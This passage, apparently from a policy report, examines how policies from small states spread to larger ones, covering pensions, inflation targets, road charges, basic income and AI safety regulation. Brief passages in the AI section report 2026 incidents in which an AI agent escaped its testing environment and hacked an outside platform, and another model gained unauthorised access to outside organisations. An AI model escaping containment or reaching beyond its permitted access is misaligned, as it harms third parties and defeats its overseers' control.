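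Gilardi could observe only a pattern of similar choices, not the copying itself, and he had to assume that parties' beliefs matched their ideology. When he counted only cuts of more than three-quarters of a percentage point in the share of pay that benefits replace, the link with unemployment results became too weak to distinguish from chance, while the link with election results remained. If anything, this suggests that electoral consequences matter more for larger reforms.

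Governments considering a basic income would probably want to know whether the politicians who introduced one elsewhere won the next election. A trial with 2,000 participants can't show this, because the other voters receive nothing and pay almost nothing. National schemes such as the one in the Marshall Islands provide political as well as economic evidence, and that evidence would be even more useful if a small state taxed its voters to fund the payments.

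### Whether officials act on results

A government that runs its own trial should find it easier to use the results than one reading about a trial abroad. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, measured how often cities used the results of their own trials. They followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on nudges. A typical trial tested a clearer letter to people with unpaid fines, or a message encouraging police applicants to turn up for an exam. They asked every city department involved whether it had used the new version after the trial, and within a year they had an answer for all 73.

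The departments adopted the new version in 27 per cent of cases, and whether it had worked made little difference. They adopted 25 per cent of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25 per cent of those with a positive effect that could have been due to chance, and 30 per cent of those with a clearly positive effect. Adoption rose somewhat with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 38 per cent in the top third, but that rise could also be due to chance. The 118 researchers and practitioners asked for predictions had expected a much steeper rise, from 13 to 49 per cent.

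Whether the city had already been sending a letter or message mattered far more. Departments kept the new version 67 per cent of the time when the trial changed an existing communication. When the trial introduced a new one, they kept it only 12 per cent of the time and otherwise stopped sending anything. The gap was just as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage costs don't explain it. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They attribute it to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a yearly letter has staff and a schedule for it, so someone only has to change the wording.

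Results seemed to matter more when departments were already sending a communication. Among the 21 trials of existing communications, departments adopted 90 per cent of the versions with a statistically significant effect and 45 per cent of the others. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the effort of starting something new is a bigger obstacle than officials' attitude to evidence. When asked what would help most, city staff ranked having senior decision-makers make adoption a priority first and stronger evidence near the bottom.

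A basic income would require a new program in most countries, because few governments have an agency that makes regular payments to every adult. Raising a child benefit that already goes to every family would mostly mean adjusting an existing program. A large government might therefore find it much easier to copy a benefit increase than a basic income from a small state, even if the evidence for both were equally good.

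### The Brazilian mayors

A field experiment in Brazil found a clearer response to research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention. They randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had found to increase tax payments. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities.

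Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used reminders by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21 points. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used them. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the effect of the invitation was only about 4 points. The session may also have worked by drawing attention to the policy, or because mayors would have followed the organisers' recommendation even without research behind it.

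In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how much weight 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, put on research. The officials first guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved their guess about a third of the way towards it, which is the weight in the minister's example. About a quarter did not change their guess.

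The officials gave larger studies more weight, though less than is statistically justified. They treated results from Colombia or Jamaica the same as results from the United States. This is encouraging for small states because it suggests policymakers don't automatically dismiss evidence from a country unlike their own. But the researchers had no comparable Brazilian study to offer, so they could not test whether the officials would have preferred one.

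### Why the American and Brazilian results differ

Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about a successful policy with mayors who did not, while DellaVigna and colleagues compared departments that had all received results, some good and some bad. Everyone at the Brazilian session heard about a policy that worked, so the session could have persuaded mayors to try it even if they would have paid little attention to how strong the evidence was.

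The American sample is also too small to rule out a response like the one in Brazil. The adoption rates of 30 and 25 per cent differ by 5 points, but with 73 trials the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −15 to +26 points. A 10-point effect of good evidence is well within that range.

The people receiving the information also differed. Brazilian mayors run their municipalities and can order a new letter, while the Behavioural Insights Team dealt mostly with staff in individual departments. This fits the American staff's view that they needed senior officials to make adoption a priority. A minister's visit to a small state's programme may therefore do more to spread it than a detailed report to the minister's department.

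Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was about ten times as persuasive in municipalities that already sent reminder letters. The estimate is imprecise and another model also fits the data well, but the effect is in the same direction as in the American trials. Attention from the person in charge and an existing routine probably both help.

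### From American cities to sovereign countries

Most of this evidence comes from governments within the same country. Shipan and Volden looked only for influence between American cities in the same state, which share a language, courts and state taxes. German officials reading about a Danish scheme have to translate the reports and work out how different pensions, rents and trade unions would change the result. Learning across national borders is therefore likely to be slower and more uncertain. Research on national reforms, such as the private pensions that spread from Chile, avoids this problem but has far fewer cases to compare.

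Competition is probably stronger between countries than between cities, at least for taxes, because a country that taxes AI capital risks losing investment to anywhere in the world, whereas a city that bans smoking in restaurants risks losing diners to places a few miles away. In the American data, competition delayed adoption in small cities and hardly affected large ones. That result would understate the pressure on Germany or Britain, which are large but also exposed to international capital markets. Competition can sometimes make rules stricter, as when companies adapt their AI products to the rules of a large market.

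Coercion also works differently between countries. No world government can pre-empt a Danish law the way North Carolina's legislature pre-empted its towns. The European Union can overrule its members on some subjects, but most countries face pressure through trade threats and loan conditions, and their governments can refuse to comply if they accept the consequences. The 94 per cent drop in the cities' odds therefore has no direct equivalent among countries.

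The figures for party control reflect a country with two national parties that have moved far apart. Most European governments are coalitions, and a party may support a basic income in one country while its sister party opposes it in another. Gilardi's results suggest that ideology still affects what governments learn from each other's experience. But they give little indication of how large the effect would be for a new payment, because he studied cuts, which save money, whereas a government that adopts a basic income has to raise taxes or cut something else.

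Cost makes the biggest difference. The American nudges and the Brazilian letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the Behavioural Insights Team had designed the American trials with city staff so that cities could easily adopt the results. Even so, the cities adopted only about a quarter of the nudges. Governments could easily adopt an expensive and disputed policy less often. On the other hand, a basic income would be harder to overlook than a letter, because a proposal to spend a tenth of national income would get the attention of every senior politician. Inertia might therefore matter less than it did in those cities, and party politics and money would matter more.

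## Small-country policies that larger countries adopted

Countries have copied whole national policies from one another before, including some that were expensive and divided voters. Three of the best-known began in Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Chile had about 11 million people at the time, slightly too many to meet the definition of a small state, while New Zealand and Singapore were well within it.

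### Chile's private pensions

Most countries run pay-as-you-go state pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. In 1981 Chile's military government replaced its pay-as-you-go system with individual accounts. Workers had to save 10 per cent of their pay with a private fund company, and their pension depended on how much they saved and how well the company invested it. José Piñera, the labour minister, led the reform, and the dictatorship did not have to win a vote on it.

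The political scientist Kurt Weyland calculates in *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* that Chile's pension funds earned an average of 13.81 per cent a year from 1981 to 1994. The economy also grew by 6 to 7 per cent a year for more than a decade, and many Latin American economists partly credited the pension reform. But the funds earned only 6.37 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003. Fees also cut savers' return for 1981 to 2000 from 11.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

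By the mid-2000s nine Latin American countries, the largest of them Mexico, had implemented versions of the Chilean pension model, and Panama became the tenth in 2008. *Reversing Pension Privatization* (2018), a Social Protection for All brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), counts thirty countries that privatised some or all of their public pensions between 1981 and 2014, including Russia, Poland and Nigeria.

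### How Latin American officials learned from Chile

Weyland interviewed decision-makers in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru. He concludes that they tried to learn from Chile's results but relied on three mental shortcuts that psychologists have documented.

People who rely on the availability shortcut give too much weight to the most vivid example. Bolivia's budget director, Helga Salinas, had been looking for a way to stem the pension system's losses when she heard Piñera speak at a business conference, and his model struck her as the answer. In El Salvador, a Chilean consultant hired to advise on modest changes to the existing system argued for replacing it. Officials in both countries overlooked a cheaper alternative that Sweden and other European countries were developing, in which the state records each worker's contributions in an account but spends the money on current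 pensions.

The representativeness shortcut leads people to draw firm conclusions from small samples and coincidences. After private pension funds had done well for a dozen years, many officials believed they would always earn more. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, doubted that markets belonged in social policy, but he agreed to the reform after advisers told him it would speed up growth. Later studies of whether private pensions had raised national saving were inconclusive.

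Anchoring keeps people close to their starting point. Bolivia and El Salvador copied Chile's pension reform especially closely, although they had far fewer workers in formal jobs and much less developed financial markets. According to the ILO brief, government bonds initially made up around 80 per cent of the pension funds' assets in both countries. Many workers were therefore lending their retirement savings to a state that had to borrow because it no longer received their contributions. Costa Rica and Brazil had experienced pension specialists who compared more options. Costa Rica added a limited private scheme to its public one, and Brazil kept its public system.

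Meseguer (2005), in *Rational Learning and Bounded Learning in the Diffusion of Policy Innovations*, objects that copying a successful neighbour can be rational. Gathering information takes time and money, so a sensible government may also start with nearby countries and good results. She found this pattern in developing countries' decisions to open up to trade. Adoption patterns alone therefore cannot show that officials reasoned badly, but Weyland's interviews provide stronger evidence. Bolivia's reformers hardly consulted the Argentines, even though Bolivia had hired the future leader of Argentina's pension team as a consultant in the late 1980s, so the cost of information is a poor explanation.

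### The World Bank's part

The rival explanation is that international organisations spread pension privatisation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Privatizing Pensions*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Mitchell Orenstein, the World Bank and the American aid agency USAID acted as "proposal actors", supplying ideas, advice and money while national governments kept the power to refuse.

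Weyland (2006), in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform*, argues that the World Bank got involved too late to have started the Latin American reforms. Chilean advisers made their important contacts in Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru between 1989 and 1991, before the Bank began its push for pension privatisation in 1992. The Bank also pressed hardest on Costa Rica and Brazil, which privatised least.

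Although Bolivia depended heavily on aid, it defied the World Bank over how to pay for its switch to individual pension accounts. Once workers' contributions go into their own accounts, a government must find other money for people who have already retired. The Bank wanted Bolivia to use the proceeds from selling state companies. President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada instead put that money into a collective fund, whose dividends were to pay $248 a year to every citizen over 65. The payment closely resembled a basic income for older people, and it helped him win re-election in 2002. But the pension costs left a budget deficit of around 4 per cent of GDP. When he tried to raise taxes to close the deficit, violent protests followed, and he resigned in 2003.

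Weyland's evidence on timing is convincing for the start of the Latin American reforms, but the World Bank later helped complete those reforms by paying for many of the Chilean consultants. The Bank had much more influence in Eastern Europe. *Social policy learning inside the World Bank* (Heneghan, 2022) describes how the Bank promoted a partly private system there through loans, conferences and visiting staff. Governments emerging from communism needed international lenders, and nearly all adopted the model.

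### The reversals

By 2018, eighteen of the thirty countries that had passed laws creating individual pension accounts had wholly or partly reversed their reforms, according to the ILO. Nine ended the accounts, and nine only reduced them or put them under government management. Thirteen of the eighteen were in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Only two of the ten Latin American countries that had put Chile's model into practice, Argentina and Bolivia, are on the ILO's list. The other three Latin American countries on the list, Venezuela, Ecuador and Nicaragua, had never fully carried out their laws.

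The cost of paying existing pensioners was a main reason for the reversals. The Argentine government had expected it to be at most 0.2 per cent of GDP, but a later estimate put it at about 3.6 per cent. Poland's costs totalled 14.4 per cent of GDP between 1999 and 2012. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments that needed to reduce their deficits could do so by taking contributions back from the private accounts. A reversal is therefore evidence of a budget shortfall as well as of disappointing pensions.

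The ILO, which had opposed privatisation from the beginning, declared the experiment a failure in its brief. The World Bank's own evaluators were milder, but *Pension Reform*, a 2006 summary of the Bank's work with 68 countries, reports that in many countries with private accounts the share of people covered by a pension had not increased. The hoped-for gains in saving and financial development had mostly not appeared. The Bank has since put more emphasis on public pensions and relieving poverty.

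The United States considered Chile's pension policy but did not adopt it. As Orenstein recounts in *Privatizing Pensions*, George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, discussed the Chilean system with Piñera in 1997 and proposed private accounts as president in 2005. Congress never voted on the plan.

Chile has now changed its original pension system. According to the Social Security Administration's *International Update* (2025), a law of March 2025 added a social insurance pension and will raise employers' contributions from 1.5 to 8.5 per cent of pay over nine years. Just over half of the final rate will still go into workers' own accounts. Marusic (2026) reported in *Super de Pensiones* in September that the regulator had issued the final investment rules for new funds based on savers' ages. It expects the change to make markets more volatile.

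### New Zealand's inflation target

Under inflation targeting, a central bank publicly commits to a particular inflation rate and adjusts interest rates to reach it. New Zealand had good reason to try this because prices rose by 6.2 per cent in 1984 and 15.4 per cent in 1985, according to Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation*. Its officials also had the example of the US Federal Reserve, which had cut American inflation from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983 by raising interest rates sharply.

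New Zealand's inflation target of 0 to 2 per cent was partly improvised. Officials took the top of the range that the finance minister, Roger Douglas, wanted and added a percentage point because the statistics overstated inflation. Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025) quotes a central bank official who recalls that they settled on the target "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". A law passed in December 1989 gave the bank its new mandate, with a deadline of the end of 1992. Inflation reached the target range in December 1991, a year early.

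The inflation target was unpopular at home. Unemployment passed 10 per cent, and in 1994 police arrested 13 protesters who had entered the central bank's foyer to demand higher inflation, as Kitco's *The mouse that roared* (2023) reports. The target does not explain the whole fall in inflation, which was well under way before the law and also happened in other rich countries.

The Federal Reserve invited the policy's architects to its annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where central bankers from around the world meet. Canada had already announced an inflation target in February 1991, ten months before New Zealand reached its own, so it could not have been acting on the final result. Britain adopted one in October 1992, three weeks after a currency crisis forced it out of the European system of linked exchange rates. It needed a new basis for its monetary policy, and New Zealand and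 Canada offered one. Sweden and Australia followed in 1993. Debelle (2018) recalls in *Twenty-five years of inflation targeting in Australia* that the framework was still untested when Australia chose it.

The United States took much longer to adopt an inflation target. Congressman Stephen Neal proposed a zero-inflation goal for the Federal Reserve in August 1989, before New Zealand's law passed, so Americans didn't get the basic idea from New Zealand. A House subcommittee blocked his proposal in 1991. Americans did study New Zealand's experience, and in 1997 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review* published an assessment of New Zealand, Canada and Britain by Frederic Mishkin and Adam Posen. Ben Bernanke later wrote a book on inflation targeting with both men and another economist. As chairman of the Federal Reserve, he announced a 2 per cent target in January 2012.

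Japan's central bank adopted a 2 per cent target a year later. When the Bank of Canada's review published the article *Inflation Targeting* (2012), both banks had announced numerical objectives, but neither called itself an inflation targeter. Even so, the policy had spread to much larger economies from a country that produces 0.2 per cent of the world's output, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Inflation Targeting*.

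New Zealand kept changing its inflation-targeting rules. In 2018 the government was adding employment to the central bank's goals. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) said this would bring the country closer to the American and Australian approach. A new government removed the employment goal in 2023. Inflation had passed 7 per cent in New Zealand and the United States in 2022, but neither country gave up its inflation target.

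### Singapore's road charge

In June 1975 Singapore began charging drivers three Singapore dollars a day for a licence to enter the city centre during the morning rush. Drivers displayed the paper licence on the windscreen, and wardens watched the entry points. Cars carrying at least four people were exempt. The number of cars entering during the charging hours fell by nearly three-quarters, and total traffic by more than 40 per cent. These drops were far larger than planners had aimed for, though the licence was not the only cause, because the government had also raised parking fees. Electronic gantries replaced the paper licences in 1998.

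A British government committee recommended serious study of road pricing in 1964, before Singapore showed that a city could collect the charge and that traffic would fall. London introduced a £5 daily charge in February 2003 under its mayor, Ken Livingstone. In the first year about 18 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone, and delays fell by roughly 30 per cent. Within about five years delays had returned to their old level, partly because of roadworks, although traffic remained lower.

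Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of a congestion charge in 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and support for the charge rose from roughly a third of residents to just over half. The city's voters then approved it in a referendum, and it became permanent in 2007. Edinburgh's voters rejected a charge by about three to one in 2005, and Manchester's did so by nearly four to one in 2008. Neither city had tried one, though voters in both could have looked at London's results. This suggests that people may need to experience a policy themselves before they support it.

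New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, proposed a congestion charge in 2007, citing Singapore's and the later ones in London and Stockholm, but the state legislature let the plan die. The state passed a law in 2019, and the governor paused the scheme just before its planned start in 2024. Drivers began paying $9 in January 2025, fifty years after Singapore's experiment began. A federal judge blocked the Trump administration's attempt to stop the charge, and traffic in the zone fell by about a tenth in the first year.

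Cities made these decisions, which limits the lesson for national policy. Stockholm has fewer people than Singapore, and New York needed state and federal approval, but the rest of the country did not have to take part.

### Policies that may only have come first

Other small countries introduced policies that much larger ones later adopted. The dates alone don't establish influence.

| Small country's policy | Largest later adopter, by output | Evidence of influence |
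|---|---|---|
| Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | Japan, 2012 | Weak. Sweden and Norway were preparing their own taxes when Finland acted, and Japan had debated one for years. |
| Sweden's national data protection law, 1973 | China, 2021 | Indirect at most. The German state of Hesse had a law in 1970, and China drew on later European Union rules. |
| Estonia's flat income tax, 1994 | Russia, 2001 | Possible. Russian reformers could see the Baltic results, but American economists had promoted the idea since the early 1980s. |

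Russia has since abandoned its single rate. Its income tax has had five rates, from 13 to 22 per cent, since 2025.

### What the successful exports share

An inflation target works much the same in a country of 3 million people as in one of 330 million, if each has its own currency. A road charge needs a busy centre and a way to collect the money. Chilean-style pensions depended more on local conditions, including developed financial markets and a state that could afford the transition, and countries that adopted them without these conditions often struggled. A basic income falls somewhere between these cases. Sending everyone the same sum is simple in a country of any size, but the taxes that fund it and their effects differ greatly between a small open economy and the United States.

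Results also came quickly. Traffic in Singapore fell sharply at once, and New Zealand reached its target in less than two years. Chile shows the risk of relying on early results. Fund returns were visible within a few years, but the outcome that mattered, the size of people's pensions, took decades to emerge. A national basic income would have the same problem, because employment figures would be available within a year but would be weak evidence of its long-run effects.

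Inflation targeting required almost no public spending and road charges brought in money, though reducing inflation led to job losses. Chile's reform, by contrast, was very expensive for governments. Its supporters presented the expense as temporary and often underestimated it, which helps explain why the policy spread and why so many countries later retreated from it. A basic income could not spread in that way, because the finance ministry would have to find several per cent of GDP in the first year.

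Piñera and the World Bank promoted private pensions abroad, and central bankers and academic economists promoted inflation targets. Basic income has an international association, a network of pilots and some wealthy backers in technology, but no major lender willing to support it, and the IMF advised the Marshall Islands to replace its scheme.

A national basic income is therefore simple to deliver but too expensive, and it only partly meets the tests of quick results and promotion. Severe AI displacement could change this by giving large countries an urgent reason to look for a new policy. Britain, for example, adopted inflation targets after its exchange-rate policy collapsed. According to *Credibility with Flexibility* (2006), in the Bank of Canada's review, the countries that introduced such targets between 1990 and 1994 had relatively poor records on inflation. A government with millions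 of newly unemployed voters might similarly accept a cost that it would refuse today.

### The exports that failed

These common features are drawn only from policies that spread, so they may be just as common among policies that did not. Suppose small countries introduced 100 new policies, ten spread, and eight of those ten had an international promoter. If 72 of the other 90 also had one, a policy would have a one in ten chance of spreading with or without a promoter. Nobody has compiled the list of failures needed for this comparison, partly because governments rarely record a decision to ignore another country's policy.

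A few failures are well documented. Hong Kong, then a British territory of more than 5 million people, tested electronic road charging from 1983 to 1985. The technology worked, but the scheme ended because of public opposition, including fears that the government would track drivers. Denmark taxed saturated fat in 2011 and repealed the tax just over a year later.

Finland's basic income trial shows that publicity and promoters are not enough to make a policy spread. The trial was cheap and famous, campaigners promoted it, and the first results came out within about two years. Yet no large country has adopted a national basic income because of it, and Finland itself let the payments end. The gain in employment was small and uncertain, unlike the clear drop in traffic in Singapore, and any country that wanted a national scheme would still have had to work out how to fund it.

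## AI safety rules in small states

Safety rules cost a government far less than a basic income, so money is a smaller obstacle to copying them. But a small state has little power over the companies building the leading AI models, most of which are in the United States or China.

A hospital in Estonia might use an American model to rank patients by urgency. The developer trains the model, tests it for dangerous abilities and decides when to change it. The hospital decides which patients the model ranks, whether a nurse checks the order and what to do after a mistake. Safety rules can put duties on either the developer or the hospital, but Estonia can enforce only some of those duties by itself.

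| Duty | Who has it | Can a small state enforce it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Developer | Hardly, because its inspectors have no access to the company's staff or computers |
| Publish safety plans and test results | Developer | Only as a condition of sale, and the company may prefer not to sell |
| Check that the system works on local patients or customers | Hospital, bank or employer | Yes |
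| Keep a person responsible for each decision | Hospital, bank or employer | Yes |
| Report incidents | Both | Yes for local users, but a foreign developer can stay silent |
| Compensate people for harm | Both | Yes for local users, but a foreign developer may have nothing in the country to seize |

The government can also set conditions as a customer. If Estonia's health service bought only from suppliers that showed their test results, a company that refused would lose the contract. That works as long as another supplier agrees to show its results.

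Rules for users of AI, such as a rule on how Estonian hospitals use it, would not have prevented some of the most worrying incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises both cases from a Euronews report.

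### The Brussels effect

In September 2023 Apple put a USB-C charging port on its new iPhones worldwide, about a year after the European Union passed a law requiring one in phones sold in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had already named this kind of influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which explained how the EU spreads its standards abroad without needing other countries' cooperation.

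She gives five conditions. The market must be big enough that companies won't abandon it. The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. It must want stricter rules than other governments have, since otherwise companies already comply. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than capital. Selling one version of the product everywhere must be cheaper than making a special version for the strict market.

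A small state can meet some of these conditions. Its parliament can pass strict rules, and its consumers are no more likely than those in a large country to move abroad because of an AI law. But its market is too small, and it often lacks the regulatory capacity as well.

Suppose a country has $n$ residents, and an AI company earns a yearly profit of $\pi$ on each of them. Complying with a new law costs the company $F$ a year, whatever the size of the country. The company stays only if

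$$n\pi > F.$$

An AI company that stays in a small state's market applies the state's new rules worldwide only if maintaining a separate version costs more than the company would lose by selling the compliant version everywhere.

If a company made a hypothetical profit of €5 per resident and compliance cost €50 million, it would stay in the EU, where it would earn €2.25 billion, but leave Finland, where it would earn €28 million. If compliance cost €5 million, it would stay in Finland but leave Malta, where it would earn less than €3 million from fewer than 600,000 residents. A small state can therefore impose duties that are cheap for foreign developers to meet, especially if it asks only for documents they have already prepared for the EU.

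Even a company that stayed in Finland would be unlikely to change its product elsewhere. Almost all its customers live outside Finland, so if it applied the Finnish rules everywhere, any loss of speed or quality would affect nearly all its sales. Keeping a separate Finnish version would probably be cheaper.

### Applying the theory to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published three months before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict whether the EU's planned AI Act would spread. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write similar laws.

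Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect, with companies following EU rules outside the EU, for some of the products that the draft law classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. High-risk products make up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. Large multinationals sell many of them, and if the rules require changes early in a system's design, a developer that sells a different version elsewhere has to maintain both in parallel. Siegmann and Anderljung thought credit scoring was less likely to be affected, because its markets are more regional. They also thought general-purpose models might be affected, since their developers would want the products that other companies build on them to satisfy EU rules by default.

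Events since then give mixed support. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU for months and Meta withheld some of its models there, and both blamed EU regulation. Software companies can evidently run separate versions for different markets, at least for a while. If they are willing to keep 450 million Europeans waiting, a country of five million could wait much longer. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* attributes any future decline in that effect to EU lawmakers who relied too much on their influence and too little on writing good rules.

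Siegmann and Anderljung identify four ways that rules can spread into other countries' laws. Two rely on economic weight. Multinationals that already follow EU rules may lobby other governments to adopt them, so that local competitors face the same costs, and the EU can make trade depend on similar laws. The other two are open to small states. Other governments can copy a small state's law because it looks well made, and a small state can promote its approach in international bodies.

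Copying a law can be less voluntary than it looks. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank that often criticises EU technology rules, objects that countries adopt European rules to keep access to the market, though the people affected had no say in them. That objection doesn't apply to a small state's rules, because a large country like Germany would copy Estonia by choice.

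### The EU and California

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

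California, by contrast, has power over developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about such dangers. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies, so the law relies mainly on publicity.

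About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In California, Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry associations opposed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that had signed the European code as meeting the state's requirements. This resembles the lobbying Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, although OpenAI was trying more to avoid a second set of rules than to burden its rivals. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so these state laws may not last.

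*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the two incidents of summer 2026 as the first test of the EU's new powers. The Commission's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission nevertheless planned formal investigations.

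If the Commission wins, small EU members will have gained influence over American developers that none of them could have had alone. Countries outside the EU may benefit too if the companies change how they test everywhere. That seems likely, because a laboratory can't easily contain its agents in a way that protects only Europeans.

### Singapore's tests and guidance

Singapore, with about six million people, has mostly avoided binding AI rules and instead offers companies tools and advice. In May 2022 the government released AI Verify, software and checklists for testing AI systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness. Ten organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Singapore Airlines, had already tried it or commented on it. A year later the government made the software free for anyone to use and change, and in 2024 it added a tool for testing language models. In 2025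 it ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

These numbers are small, but the participants include companies that a country of six million could not have forced to take part. The participants volunteered and are probably more careful than average, so the results are weak evidence of what a compulsory test would find.

There is some evidence that Singapore's work has spread. In 2023 its officials and the American standards agency NIST published a joint table that matches the steps in AI Verify to those in NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company that has followed one framework can therefore reuse much of the work for the other, but the United States did not adopt anything from AI Verify.

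The clearest case of copying is in South-East Asia. In February 2024 the ten members of the regional association ASEAN, including Indonesia, with about 285 million people, endorsed a guide to AI governance. It has the same four main parts as Singapore's 2019 framework, in nearly the same words. But the guide is voluntary. When Vietnam, also a member, passed a binding AI law in December 2025, it sorted systems by risk, as the EU does.

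In January 2026 Singapore published guidance on AI agents, systems that can take actions such as making payments or editing files. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It was among the first government guidance on agents, which have since become common. Large countries could find it useful because it deals with a problem they all face at once. It's too early to judge its influence, and uptake will be hard to measure because organisations don't have to follow the guidance or report that they do.

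### Malta's certificates

In 2018 Malta set up a Digital Innovation Authority, which began by offering voluntary certificates for blockchain systems. The authority announced in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (October 2019) that it would extend the scheme to AI, describing this as the world's first national AI certification programme.

The programme opened in summer 2020. A company applied for a certificate for one system in one use, described how the system handled failures and met Malta's ethical principles, and named a person responsible for it. The authority accredited at least five auditors to check these claims. *AI Certification* (2021) rated the programme's design highly, largely because a dedicated regulator ran it, and reported that the programme's designers expected demand from government buyers, businesses and consumers to drive adoption.

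*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), co-written by the authority's first chief executive, Stephen McCarthy, defends voluntary certification as a way to avoid stifling innovation. But McCarthy and his colleagues wanted certification to be compulsory for AI in regulated and critical activities.

The expected demand for Malta's AI certification does not seem to have come. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) does not give the number of certificates issued. The authority earned €20,000 from its own operations that year, down from €108,500 the year before, and received €2.4 million from the government. Its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that interest was growing, but gave no figures. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in its database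 of AI policies, now lists the scheme as inactive. A few companies may have taken part, or none, but the scheme was clearly not a success.

A certificate is worth paying for if customers ask for it. Few buyers outside Malta had reason to know what Malta's certificate meant, and Malta had too few buyers of its own to make it worthwhile. A larger country that copied the design might have been more successful, but Malta's experience provided no evidence on whether certified systems were safer.

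### Supervised test environments

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on how to comply with the law. Britain's financial regulator popularized the idea from 2016, so this policy spread from a large country to small ones. The AI Act now requires every EU member to set up or join a sandbox for AI.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority runs a sandbox for technology in general. According to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, ten applications were active that year. Three participants finished, two continued from earlier years, two joined, two applications were still under review and one company withdrew. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies many of its laws, opened a sandbox for AI and privacy in 2021 and chose four projects from 25 applicants in the first round. Denmark admitted two projects to its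 AI sandbox in 2024.

With so few participants, these sandboxes cannot show whether supervision makes AI safer. They are useful because officials learn where the law is unclear and what companies find hard. Malta has shared some of these lessons. Several other EU members asked the authority to present its sandbox, and the authority helped a group of national officials draft the EU's detailed rules on AI sandboxes. It also reports that Malta was the first member to publish national legislation fully implementing the AI Act.

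Malta's experience has thus had more influence through EU committees than its certificates had in the market. Malta's authority will also have more power under the AI Act. It can fine companies up to €350,000 or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ganado Advocates' *Malta’s AI Act Framework*. A company that left Malta to avoid these fines would face the same Act in the other 26 EU countries.

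### The playbook for small states

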